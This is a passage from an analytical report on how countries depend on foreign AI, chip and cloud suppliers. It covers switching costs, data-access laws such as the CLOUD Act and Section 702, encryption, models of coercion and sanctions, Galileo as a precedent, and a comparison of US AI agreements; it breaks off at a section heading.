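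Huawei's customers had more time, but they could not know in advance how much. In May 2019 the United States barred companies from supplying American technology to Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, without a licence. A temporary licence then let them keep supporting existing networks and phones for 90 days. The Commerce Department extended it several times, never by much more than three months, and let it lapse in August 2020. Network operators got about 15 months in all.

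Both reprieves were discretionary, as Chavez points out. Both also protected Americans, since Kaspersky had many American customers and some rural phone companies relied on Huawei equipment. A foreign hospital could not assume that the US government would grant a similar reprieve if only foreigners stood to lose their updates.

A supplier can also give its newest capabilities to some customers before others. Z.ai did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also restricted the most sensitive features to vetted security partners, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes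 a similar arrangement that month, with two levels of access for approved defenders.

Such a head start can be valuable, since Z.ai said it had already identified 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. But the supplier, or the state behind it, chooses who gets the head start. A two-week delay could matter a great deal to the national agency that has to protect a hospital's network, even though it makes no difference to the hospital's X-ray service.

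## How do technical standards and data-flow rules tie a country to a supplier?

A hospital that dislikes a supplier's updates can look for another supplier, but by then it may have built its staff training, software and safety approvals around the first one. Technical standards largely determine how much of that work it would have to repeat. Data rules affect where a supplier may process patients' records and which governments can order it to hand them over.

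### How a cheaper rival can lose

Suppose a country's health ministry pays €10 million a year for a service that reads X-rays for all its hospitals, and a rival offers an equally accurate one for €8 million. Switching would save the ministry €8 million over a four-year contract. But the regulator requires six months of side-by-side testing first, during which the ministry has to pay both suppliers.

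| | Software tied to one maker's chips | Software that runs on several makers' chips |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining staff | €2m | €2m |
| Rewriting software | €3m | €0.5m |
| Certifying the new system | €1m | €1m |
| Paying the rival during testing | €4m | €4m |
| **Total cost of switching** | **€10m** | **€7.5m** |
| **Saving over four years** | **€8m** | **€8m** |

If the software is tied to one maker's chips, the rival loses even though it is 20 per cent cheaper. The current supplier could raise its price by almost €500,000 a year before the ministry had a financial reason to leave. If the software runs on several makers' chips, the rival narrowly wins.

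If the service were suddenly cut off, the ministry would willingly pay €10 million to restore it, but money would not shorten the six months of testing. A regulator might allow shorter tests in an emergency, at some risk to patients.

### Standards that help or hinder switching

Programmers have used Nvidia's CUDA platform since 2007 to write software for the company's chips. CUDA is free, but Nvidia supports it only on its own hardware. A company that has tuned its code by hand for CUDA must rewrite and retest much of it to use chips from AMD or Huawei. Developers who write in PyTorch, an open-source framework that supports several makers' chips, usually have less to change. AI coding agents are also making it cheaper to rewrite code, so retraining and certification will probably make up a growing share of the cost of switching suppliers.

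Open formats make switching easier. Most hospitals store X-rays in DICOM, a format that any manufacturer may use, so a health ministry can give a rival supplier its old scans to test on. A hospital cannot export a hosted model, because the supplier keeps the weights, but it can keep the examples it used to adapt and test the model and reuse them with the next one.

Some layers of a customer's system may be much easier to move than others. In a French parliamentary hearing on digital dependence, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Microsoft said that about two-thirds of its cloud customers' virtual machines run Linux, an open-source operating system. Another provider can run Linux, but it may not offer the same databases or login system. Google complained at the hearing that older software companies use legal terms to lock customers in. Google has less than 10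 per cent of the French cloud market, so it would gain if customers could move more easily.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, generally bars cloud providers from requiring more than two months' notice from customers who want to leave. It also bans switching charges from 12 January 2027, but customers still have to retrain their staff and certify the new system.

Security certification can leave a customer with fewer suppliers to switch to. France's SecNumCloud label, for clouds that hold sensitive data, combines security requirements with limits on foreign ownership. Google told the hearing that it could not qualify because it is American. Its technology still reaches this market through S3NS, the Thales-controlled company. S3NS's service obtained the label in December 2025 for infrastructure, platforms and containers, but not for ready-made software. A French ministry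 that insists on the label is better protected from foreign orders but has fewer suppliers to choose from, and it may still depend on Google's updates.

### Buying the whole stack as one package

Some governments buy chips, networking and software together. Meinhardt and colleagues found 25 countries where Nvidia had led or supported building "AI factories", ready-made data centres, some of which can start running within 90 days. This gives a government with few engineers a working system much sooner. But a rival with a better chip may be unable to replace Nvidia's without disrupting the rest of the package.

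In *The Future of AI Export Deals*, Leicht describes two ways an AI developer could use an export deal to keep a country as a customer. The contract could require the country to run only that developer's models, or the developer could supply chips that run its own models especially well, as Google can with its TPUs. A lawyer reading the contract might miss the second method because it needs no objectionable clause. Leicht thinks it is too early to say where switching costs will be highest, but suspects infrastructure, because a data centre is expensive and hard to repurpose.

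France's national health data platform shows how a temporary choice of supplier can last. The government set it up in 2019 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, supposedly for two years. *L'urgence d'agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, the report of a Senate inquiry, found that it was still there in 2025. The health ministry said that only Microsoft had met all its requirements. Documents given to the inquiry suggested that a French alternative was secure enough, but would have cost more and taken five to eight months longer. The government never carried out its plan to leave Azure, and the inquiry expected a move to cost far more than a protected service would have cost at the start. The inquiry favoured European suppliers in general, but the timeline alone reflects badly on the government.

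### Why local storage does not prevent disclosure

A government worried about foreign access to its hospitals' records may require companies to store them inside the country (data localisation). But foreign access also depends on who holds the data, who has the encryption keys and which country's courts have jurisdiction over the holder. The table shows what American investigators could get with a warrant under the CLOUD Act.

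| Where the hospital keeps its scans | What the warrant could obtain |
|---|---|
| American cloud, data centre abroad, provider has the keys | Readable scans |
| American cloud, data centre in the hospital's country, provider has the keys | Readable scans |
| The same local data centre, but only the hospital has the keys | Scrambled files and some records of their use |
| Local cloud company that also does business in the United States | Possibly readable scans, if American courts have jurisdiction over it |
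| Local company with no American ties | Nothing directly; investigators would have to ask the local authorities |

In 2016, an appeals court ruled that American investigators in a drugs case could not use a warrant to obtain emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. In 2018, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) points out that the Act does not define this phrase. The definition could decide a case about a sovereign cloud if a European subsidiary holds the data but its American parent's engineers could retrieve it. The Act can also apply to companies based outside the United States that are subject to American jurisdiction (Inside Privacy, 2019).

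To obtain the contents of an account under the Act, investigators must persuade an independent judge that it probably contains evidence of a specific crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019). They could not lawfully use such a warrant to copy a hospital's whole archive out of curiosity. The department also points out that France, Britain and many other countries claim similar powers over data abroad, and Microsoft told the French hearing that the EU's own e-evidence regulation includes such powers too. That is a fair reply to Europeans who treat the Act as uniquely American. But the United States gains far more from this kind of power in practice, because French hospitals use American clouds and few American hospitals use French ones.

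A provider can ask an American judge to cancel or change an order to disclose a customer's data (Morgan Lewis, *Government Requests for Data*, 2018). This procedure covers foreign customers living outside the United States, but only if disclosure could break the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington. Chavez names Britain and Australia as countries with agreements in force. To contest an order for the data of a hospital in Malaysia, which has no such agreement, the provider would have to rely on more general arguments about respect for foreign law.

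Disclosures of European public-sector data seem to be rare. In June 2025, Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France said under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never go to the US government without French consent, but he said this had never happened, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. Microsoft said in 2026 that it had never given foreign authorities data from a French public-sector customer. However, Chavez notes that Microsoft had handed over a European business customer's content, according to the company's report for the second half of 2025.

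### Section 702 after its repeal

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American agencies collect foreign intelligence with providers' secret help. The agencies could target non-Americans believed to be abroad. A court approved the general procedures each year, but not the individual targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. A health minister's email account could well be a target, though a hospital's X-rays are unlikely to be.

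FISA Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress had not renewed it, but collection under it continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay in force until they expire, and that the court can still punish a provider that refuses to comply. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives 17 March 2027 as the date the orders end and reports that senior Democrats want to renew the law before the new Congress meets.

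Much of the debate in Congress is about whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Such a warrant would not protect a foreign hospital. The hospital would be better protected if Congress let the power end, because the government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. Even then, agencies could tap networks abroad without any provider's help under another presidential order, Executive Order 12333.

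### The EU–US Data Privacy Framework

European law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. In 2023 the European Commission decided that American companies that joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework met this standard. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part by November 2026. The decision relies on an executive order in which President Biden limited surveillance and created a court to review complaints, and a later president could revoke that order.

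The European Court of Justice had struck down two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, over American surveillance (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025). Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who also chaired the 2026 hearing on digital dependence, challenged the third. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed the following month. His appeal asks the judges to annul the Commission's decision, according to the notice in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The judges had not ruled by 19 November (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026).

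The US Supreme Court added to the doubts in *Trump v. Slaughter*, when it upheld the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' promises under the framework. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* argues that the ruling has major consequences for data transfers. The officials who run the framework on both sides told a conference in November that it still works, and the Commission's representative said that the ruling mainly concerned commercial enforcement, not government access. That distinction is sound, but a president who can dismiss members of a commission set up by Congress may also be able to pressure a review court that rests on an executive order.

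If the judges annul the framework, a European hospital that sends scans to an American service will need another legal basis, such as standard contractual clauses. The Commission negotiated a replacement after both earlier court defeats, which suggests that it wanted to avoid a lasting interruption to data transfers. The threat of annulment also gives Europe some leverage, since American companies want European customers. The United States accepted new limits on its surveillance partly to keep the data flowing.

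### China's powers over its providers

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist intelligence work. Its 2021 Data Security Law requires them to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. Neither law requires a warrant from an independent judge, so the legal safeguards are weaker than those for a CLOUD Act warrant.

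It is less clear how far these laws reach abroad. Unlike the CLOUD Act, they do not explicitly cover data stored overseas, and in 2020 the Chinese government proposed that states should not use companies to obtain data in other countries without those countries' permission. But a company whose owners, managers and most of its staff are in China would find it very hard to refuse a demand from Beijing. A hospital that uses a Chinese provider's local data centre should therefore ask who holds the data and the encryption keys, as it would with an American provider.

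How the hospital uses a Chinese model also matters. DeepSeek stores users' personal data in China, according to its privacy policy. But if the hospital runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own machines and blocks outside connections, the company holds no scans it could hand over.

### What trade agreements stop a government from demanding

Trade agreements can limit what a dependent country may ask of foreign suppliers. Two influential examples are the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Malaysia and Japan, and the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA).

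| Government demand | CPTPP | USMCA |
|---|---|---|
| Stop data from leaving the country | Only as far as a legitimate public policy goal requires | Only as far as a legitimate public policy goal requires |
| Use local computers as a condition of doing business | Same exception | No such exception in the clause, though general exceptions may apply |
| Show source code as a condition of sale | Banned for mass-market software; allowed for critical infrastructure | Banned, with no exception for critical infrastructure in the clause |
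| Show source code to a regulator | No specific exception for investigations | Allowed for a specific investigation or inspection, with confidentiality safeguards |
| Include such terms in public procurement | Outside these rules | Outside these rules |

The health ministry can therefore still require local storage or access to code when it buys a service itself. Both agreements also exempt information that a government holds or that a company processes for it, which probably covers a public hospital's records. The clauses matter more for private hospitals. Under the USMCA, a regulator could inspect the code of an X-ray product that had missed tumours, but it could not routinely demand code from every foreign company before allowing sales.

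Companies reasonably want this protection, because a government could pass their code to a domestic competitor. But the protection may prevent a regulator from looking for a fault until it has already harmed someone. For AI models, source code is often less useful to inspect than the weights, which do most to determine how a model reads an X-ray. Neither agreement mentions weights, so it is unclear whether the ban covers them. A regulator can probably learn more by testing the model on local scans, which a source-code clause does not prevent.

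In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for data-flow and source-code proposals at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies at home. It later included a source-code commitment in its trade agreement with Malaysia. These clauses restrain the country that buys the technology but do not limit the supplier state's power to order disclosure.

### What encryption protects

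Encryption with a key that only the hospital holds protects scans well while they are stored or being sent between computers. The cloud provider may still know who logged in, when, and how many scans they sent. The hospital also has to look after the key, because losing it could mean losing the scans.

Confidential computing is meant to protect the scan during analysis, when the model needs a readable image. The processor sets aside a protected area, encrypts its memory and signs a report of the software running inside. The hospital's computer checks the report and sends the decryption key only if the software matches what it expects. The cloud provider's administrators should then be unable to read the scan, even though they run the machine.

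Someone with physical access to a server may be able to get around confidential computing. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors and used them to undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A cloud provider has physical access to all its servers, though a court order requiring it to attack a customer's protection would be a much bigger step than a routine demand for files. Chavez considers confidential computing an incomplete answer for now, especially for training large models.

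Confidential computing, like ordinary encryption, does not protect against a cut-off. It may even add a dependency, because the hospital normally relies on certificates from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, all American companies, to check the processor's report.

### Open data flows or local storage?

Localisation lets local regulators inspect the machines and local courts enforce their orders, and the hospital can keep working if an undersea cable breaks. It may also help domestic companies gain customers and experience. But it protects against foreign disclosure orders mainly when an organisation beyond the foreign courts' reach also holds the data or the keys.

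Open data flows give a small country more suppliers and services, since few companies will build a data centre for a handful of hospitals. Developers can also test a model on patients from many countries, which makes it more likely to work for all of them. A copy of the data stored abroad can also survive a disaster at home. Localisation rules can prevent this. Ukraine could move its government records to foreign clouds in 2022 only because it had changed its law a week before Russia's full-scale invasion.

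Under the USMCA's compromise for banks, a government may not require a bank to use local computers as long as the government's financial regulators have immediate, complete and continuing access to the data abroad. For hospitals, that kind of access would be enough for inspections, but it would end if the foreign service were cut off. A health ministry could instead require hospitals to keep a working copy of their records in the country and let them store an encrypted copy abroad if they hold the keys.

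## When does a threat to cut off supply succeed?

A ministry that keeps a working copy of its hospitals' records in its own country can hold out longer if a foreign supplier cuts it off, so it has less reason to give in to a threat. Governments can estimate how much difference this makes with a simple calculation, although they usually have to guess several of the numbers.

### Comparing the loss with the demand

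Suppose a supplier state tells a dependent country to repeal a tax on foreign technology companies, and threatens to cut off its AI services if it refuses. Repeal would cost the country $1.5 billion. The loss from a cut-off is the daily loss multiplied by the number of days without service:

loss = daily loss × (replacement time − cover time)

If the cover time is longer than the replacement time, the loss is zero. A government that cares only about money gives in if the probability of a cut-off times the loss exceeds the cost of meeting the demand.

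In this invented example, a cut-off would cost the country $20 million a day, and replacing the services would take 180 days. The government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the supplier state would carry out its threat.

| | 30 days of cover | 120 days of cover |
|---|---|---|
| Days without service | 150 | 60 |
| Loss from a cut-off | $3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Expected loss at 80 per cent | $2.4 billion | $0.96 billion |
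| Response to a $1.5 billion demand | Gives way | Refuses |

With 120 days of cover, the country would refuse even if it were certain of a cut-off, because accepting the demand would be worse than bearing the whole loss. If it put the chance of a cut-off at 80 per cent, 87 days of cover would be enough, which is less than half the replacement time.

The calculation leaves out several factors, including changes in the daily loss, which may rise as faults build up or fall as staff find ways to cope. The supplier state may also restore service early. The June 2026 restriction lasted 18 days, so a country with 30 days of cover would have lost nothing under this formula. If a supplier state cut off several countries at once, they would compete for the same substitutes, so each would need longer to replace the service.

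Governments also care about more than money. Patients could die in a cut-off, and a government could lose the next election over a concession that costs little money. A country that gives way may also soon face a second demand. If it expects one of the same size, conceding costs $3 billion in total, and it should refuse even with 30 days of cover.

### Believing the threat and the promise

If the threatened country refuses, the supplier state has to decide whether to carry out a cut-off that would hurt its own firms. Suppose those firms make $1 million a day in profit from the country. A 150-day cut-off would cost them $150 million. If their customers never came back, the firms would lose about $1.8 billion in profit over five years.

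The supplier state probably doesn't know exactly how much cover the country has. Suppose it thinks the country is as likely to refuse as to give way, and that repeal would be worth $1.5 billion to it. The expected gain from the threat is then $750 million. If the supplier carries out 80 per cent of refused threats, the expected cost is $60 million if the customers return and about $730 million if they leave for good. In the second case the expected gain barely exceeds the cost, and any retaliation would turn it into a loss.

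Real supplier states may worry less than this about their firms' profits. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research, finds that sanctions usually do little lasting harm to the states that impose them, partly because these states tend to be larger than their targets and can choose when and how to act. *International Economic Sanctions* describes a model by the economists Jonathan Eaton and Maxim Engers in which sanctions succeed only if the state imposing them can bear the costs for longer than the target can resist.

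Concern for its reputation can make a supplier state more or less willing to cut off supply. It may carry out a threat that has already failed so that the next country it threatens will believe it. Felbermayr and colleagues think this partly explains why states keep imposing sanctions that rarely change anyone's policy. But a cut-off also shows every other customer that the supply is unreliable.

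The dependent country also has to trust the supplier state to maintain supply after a concession, or even a serious threat can fail. If there is an 80 per cent chance of a cut-off after a refusal and a 40 per cent chance even after a concession, conceding lowers the risk by only 40 percentage points. That reduction is worth $1.2 billion in the example with 30 days of cover, so the country should refuse the $1.5 billion demand.

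*What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions* (Drezner, 2026) lists the inability to remove sanctions among the problems that control over a network cannot fix. Felbermayr and colleagues report that states are less likely to lift financial and travel sanctions than other kinds, possibly because they cost so little to maintain. The same may be true of a cut-off of AI services to a small country. It would cost the supplier state almost nothing, so the small country would find the threat easy to believe, but it would also have reason to fear that the cut-off might never end.

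Chatham House calls recent American policy on chip exports inconsistent, because the administration has relaxed some controls while Congress has pushed to tighten others. Such inconsistency makes American promises harder to rely on, even when no official intends to break them.

### What formal models add

Economists have recently built models of this kind of bargaining. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, study a powerful state, or hegemon, that controls something foreign companies need. A company compares its position if it meets the hegemon's demand and keeps its access (*V* − *T*) with its position if it refuses and loses access (*V*₀). Here *T* is what the demand costs it. It complies only if

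*V* − *T* ≥ *V*₀

The supplier state can therefore demand at most *V* − *V*₀, the whole benefit of access. In the example with 30 days of cover, it could have demanded almost $2.4 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

The hegemon gains when the dependent country's alternatives get worse, so it may offer its own service cheaply or press foreign companies to stop using local services. A better alternative helps the dependent country even if the country never uses it, because the hegemon then has to demand less.

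This can make everyone poorer. In the simplest version of the model, which is about financial services, governments expect the hegemon to take all the benefits of trade, so they stop using its services entirely and each relies on a less efficient system of its own. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that this result is extreme, but the risk of losing customers gives the hegemon a reason to limit its own coercion. If other countries believe it will, they keep buying from it, and both sides are better off.

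In the model, a supplier's power also rises steeply as it approaches a monopoly. Under a standard formula of the kind the three economists use, losing a supplier that provides a share *s* of an input multiplies the input's cost by 1/(1 − *s*), raised to the power 1/(*e* − 1), where *e* measures how easily buyers can substitute one supplier for another. If *e* is 5, losing a supplier with 95 per cent of the market raises the cost by 111 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for a supplier with 85 per cent and 41 per cent for one with 75 per cent. Reducing a supplier's share from 95 to 85 per cent therefore helps buyers far more than reducing it from 85 to 75 per cent. The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand, which they may be unable to do when AI chips are scarce.

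Clayton and colleagues estimate that American power rests heavily on financial services and China's almost entirely on manufacturing. They do not estimate power over AI separately.

A supplier state must also choose whom to threaten. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026) gives the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. To stop ASML from selling a machine to China, the United States could put pressure on the company or on the Dutch government. Companies are often easier targets because each considers only its own costs, while a government would also consider the effects on others. For example, if one hospital group drops a Chinese model under American pressure, local engineers have less reason to learn to use it, which makes it easier for the next group to drop it too.

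Threatening the government makes more sense when the supplier state has power over one industry but wants a change in another. A hospital that fears losing its X-ray service cannot make a phone company remove its Huawei equipment, but its government can.

### How often threats have worked

Researchers have counted hundreds of attempts at economic coercion, and the success rates they report differ widely. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases in which a state threatened or imposed sanctions, and the final outcome is known for 1,024 of them.

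| What counts as success | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, fully or partly | 27% | 38% |
| The researchers judge that the state making the demand did better than the target | 32% | 44% |
| The target gives in, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 41% | 56% |

Many researchers believe that threats work better than sanctions, because a target that would give in to sanctions has good reason to do so before they start. States therefore impose sanctions mostly on targets determined to resist. Felbermayr and colleagues report that imposed sanctions succeed about a quarter of the time, and that including threats raises the rate to more than half. But in the table, the rate passes half only if settlements count as successes and unknown outcomes are left out.

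Morgan and colleagues also report results separately for threats and imposed sanctions. If settlements count as successes, threats alone succeeded in 262 of 567 cases (46 per cent), somewhat more often than imposed sanctions, which succeeded in 314 of 845 (37 per cent).

The older dispute over how often sanctions succeed was even wider. A well-known study by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott put the success rate at about a third. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed 115 of their cases and accepted only five as successes, according to *Sanctions Effectiveness*. He thought military force had settled many of the others.

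None of these rates is a good estimate of how often threats over AI would succeed. The cases that Morgan and colleagues collected end in 2005, and almost half are ordinary trade disputes. The data also miss unspoken threats. If a government quietly drops a policy because it fears losing its cloud services, researchers are unlikely to record it.

Drezner's conditions for a successful threat include a clear demand, costs that fall on the target's elite, and the absence of a "black knight", a rival power that helps the target. He points out that this help has to be a workable substitute. For a country under American pressure, China is the obvious black knight because of its open-weight models, but those models are not a workable substitute if the country is short of chips.

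A threat is also more likely to succeed when the two states do not expect to clash in future, because a friend worries less than an enemy that conceding will weaken it in the next dispute. American threats over AI might therefore work best against allies, who also buy the most American AI. *Trade Composition and Acquiescence to Sanction Threats* finds that countries are more resilient to threats from states with which they trade similar goods, as when two countries sell each other cars. Few of America's allies sell it advanced AI models, which suggests they would be less resilient to such threats.

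### Threatening back

A dependent country may also control something the supplier state needs. China, for example, refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). These metals go into magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. On 9 October 2025, shortly after the United States extended its export controls to affiliates of restricted companies, China announced broad new controls on rare earth exports, including case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips.

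President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. He and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its affiliates rule for the same period. China obtained this concession on American export controls before most of its own new controls took effect.

The rare-earth threat was probably strong because new mines and refineries take years to build. It was not the only reason for the truce, which also covered tariffs and Chinese purchases of American farm goods. Using this leverage also had a downside for China. After China restricted some rare earths that April, the US Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, the main American producer.

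Few countries have anything as powerful as China's rare earths, but several have some leverage of their own.

| What a country could withhold | Who could do it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | The Netherlands, through ASML | ASML uses American parts, and a halt would hurt chip factories in Taiwan first |
| Critical minerals | China, above all | Buyers look for other sources once they fear a cut-off |
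| Access to its market | The European Union, China | Its own hospitals and companies lose the service too |
| Sites and energy for data centres | The Gulf states, Malaysia | Operators can move work elsewhere, and future investors may stay away |

A halt in sales of chipmaking machines would take effect slowly, because chip factories could keep using the machines they have, at least until those needed servicing. A government that hosts a data centre could cut off the centre's electricity the same day. A foreign company that has spent billions on a data centre cannot move it, so the host government has more leverage after construction than before. But the threat to cut off power is not very believable if a hospital in the host country runs its X-ray service from that data centre.

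Refusing to buy can also put pressure on a supplier. Graylin and Rosenwasser say Beijing tried to create demand for domestic chips by discouraging Chinese laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200s, even though these were better than the Chinese chips available. China could do this because it has a large market and its own chipmakers, but a small customer's refusal would have little effect on the supplier.

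### Why Europe built Galileo

Customers who fear a cut-off tend to look for alternatives. In *Geoeconomic Pressure*, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues (2026) used language models to search company documents for signs of government pressure. They find that companies hit by tariffs mostly change their prices, while those hit by export controls are disproportionately likely to invest in research and development. According to Pflueger's summary of the results in *Discussion* (2026), sanctions lead companies to change their supply chains. The data include earnings calls, in which executives may exaggerate to investors how well their companies are adapting.

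Satellite navigation shows how far governments may go to avoid depending on a foreign supplier. The Global Positioning System (GPS) belongs to the United States, which for years deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The United States stopped doing this in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. The European Commission had proposed a European system, Galileo, in February 1999, arguing that dependence on GPS raised strategic questions because Europe did not control it (EUR-Lex summary). In a later document, the Commission warned that civilian users could be cut off in a crisis and complained of a "total absence of guarantee" (Times Higher Education's *Commission warning 'rings alarm bell' for consequences of Galileo failure*).

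American officials spent years trying to reassure the Europeans about GPS, and SpaceNews says they repeatedly explained that a joint civil and military board oversaw it. But Washington also objected to Galileo. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers about its risks for NATO operations (Space Daily, *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts*, 2001).

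According to the Commission's reply, published in Times Higher Education as *Response to US action on frequencies to be used by Galileo* (2002), the United States wanted to be able to jam all non-military navigation signals without disrupting its own military signal. Galileo's encrypted government signal was going to share frequencies with the American military signal, which would have made this impossible. The United States was legitimately worried that enemies or terrorists could use the European signal. But asking for the ability to jam Galileo was a poor way to convince Europeans that they didn't need their own system. In 2004 the two sides compromised, and Europe changed its signal to avoid the overlap.

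The Commission first estimated that Galileo would cost €2.2 billion to €2.95 billion, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The system was due to be working by 2008 but began initial services on 15 December 2016 (ESA, *Galileo begins serving the globe*, 2016), almost 18 years after the proposal. By then the expected cost up to 2020 had reached about €10 billion, and a 2014 launch had put two satellites into the wrong orbit, according to *Europe's own satnav Galileo goes live (Update)* (2016).

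European allies of the United States built their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, partly because they feared being cut off from GPS, although the United States never did this. The European Commission also expected Galileo to add some €90 billion to the European economy over 20 years. Europeans still use GPS, but modern phones generally use both systems, so the United States has lost much of its power to threaten them with a cutoff.

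That power lasted a long time, however, because Europe needed almost 18 years to build a replacement. A country can switch to an existing AI model much faster than it can launch satellites. But a navigation satellite works for many years, while developers often replace an AI model after about a year, so a country that wanted its own models would have to keep building new ones.

### Did customers leave American AI after June 2026?

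Woodward and Rogoyski argue that coercion drives customers away, and does so faster when repeated. The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 gave foreign customers a similar reason to leave, though it was probably not coercion.

Rivals tried to benefit from the withdrawal. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three launches soon afterwards as responses to it. China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen the day after that. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised its new model as free of export-control risk. Models take much longer than a day or two to develop, so the withdrawal can have affected only the timing and marketing of the first two. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that build on Qwen, but both countries had already chosen it in 2025.

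Graylin and Rosenwasser's strongest figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one account. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of this change must have happened before June, because they published the figure on 1 July, less than three weeks after the withdrawal. Developers who use OpenRouter can also switch models easily and may care more than most about price, so they are a poor guide to what hospitals and ministries do.

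James Lewis, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, says that European and Asian customers now look to less erratic suppliers, but he gives no usage figures. A convincing test would compare what foreign and American customers spent on American models before and after 12 June. If foreign spending fell relative to American spending, the withdrawal would be a likely cause. Neither article makes that comparison, so the claim that customers left because of the June withdrawal is unproven.

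It may also be too early to tell, because large organisations have contracts to finish and new systems to test. Some customers may protect themselves without leaving. If a hospital keeps paying for Claude but has a tested French or Chinese model on standby, Anthropic's sales figures would not show a lost customer, but a threat to cut the hospital off would be much weaker.

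## What do current AI agreements promise, and to whom?

A hospital can keep a tested model on standby without asking any government, but a health ministry that will need new chips for years can't secure them that way. Several governments have therefore sought agreements with the United States. Most of the resulting agreements specify how the dependent country will protect American technology far more precisely than how long the United States will keep supplying it.

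### Six arrangements side by side

Some of the texts are public, including the trade agreement between the United States and Malaysia and the executive order behind the American AI Exports Program, a scheme to help American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. Neither side appears to have published the full text of the American AI partnerships with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, so outsiders have to rely on official summaries. Pax Silica is a group of countries that the State Department brought together in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain. The Chinese company Huawei hopes to supply chips to Malaysia's government, but the terms of its offer do not seem to be public.

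| Arrangement | What the dependent country undertakes | What the supplier state undertakes | Grounds for stopping, and notice | Disputes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Malaysia trade agreement | To align with US export controls, accept US product approvals and let data flow ("shall") | To apply an agreed tariff ("shall"); to take cooperation into account in export controls ("may") | Either side can leave for any reason with 180 days' notice | Consultation "when practicable"; no tribunal | Signed, apparently not in force |
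| US–UAE AI partnership | To keep to security standards and accept audits (wording not public) | To keep supplying chips while the UAE meets the security terms ("ironclad", according to officials) | Breach of the security terms; notice not public | Joint oversight; no known tribunal | Operating |
| US–Saudi AI partnership | To meet security and reporting conditions (wording not public) | To give access to American AI systems (wording not public) | Breach of licence conditions; a licence can end without notice | No known procedure | Operating |
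| Pax Silica | To pursue shared aims | To pursue the same aims | No known promise of supply | No tribunal | Political commitment only |
| American AI Exports Program | Depends on the deal | To back selected deals with diplomacy and finance | Depends on the deal; export controls still apply | Depends on the deal | Operating under an executive order |
| Huawei's offer to Malaysia | To pay for the chips | No public promise from Beijing | Not public | Not public | Malaysia reportedly plans a system with Chinese technology |

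In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a duty and "may" leaves a choice. Of the six agreements, only the Malaysian one shows in detail which verb applies to each side.

### What Malaysia undertook

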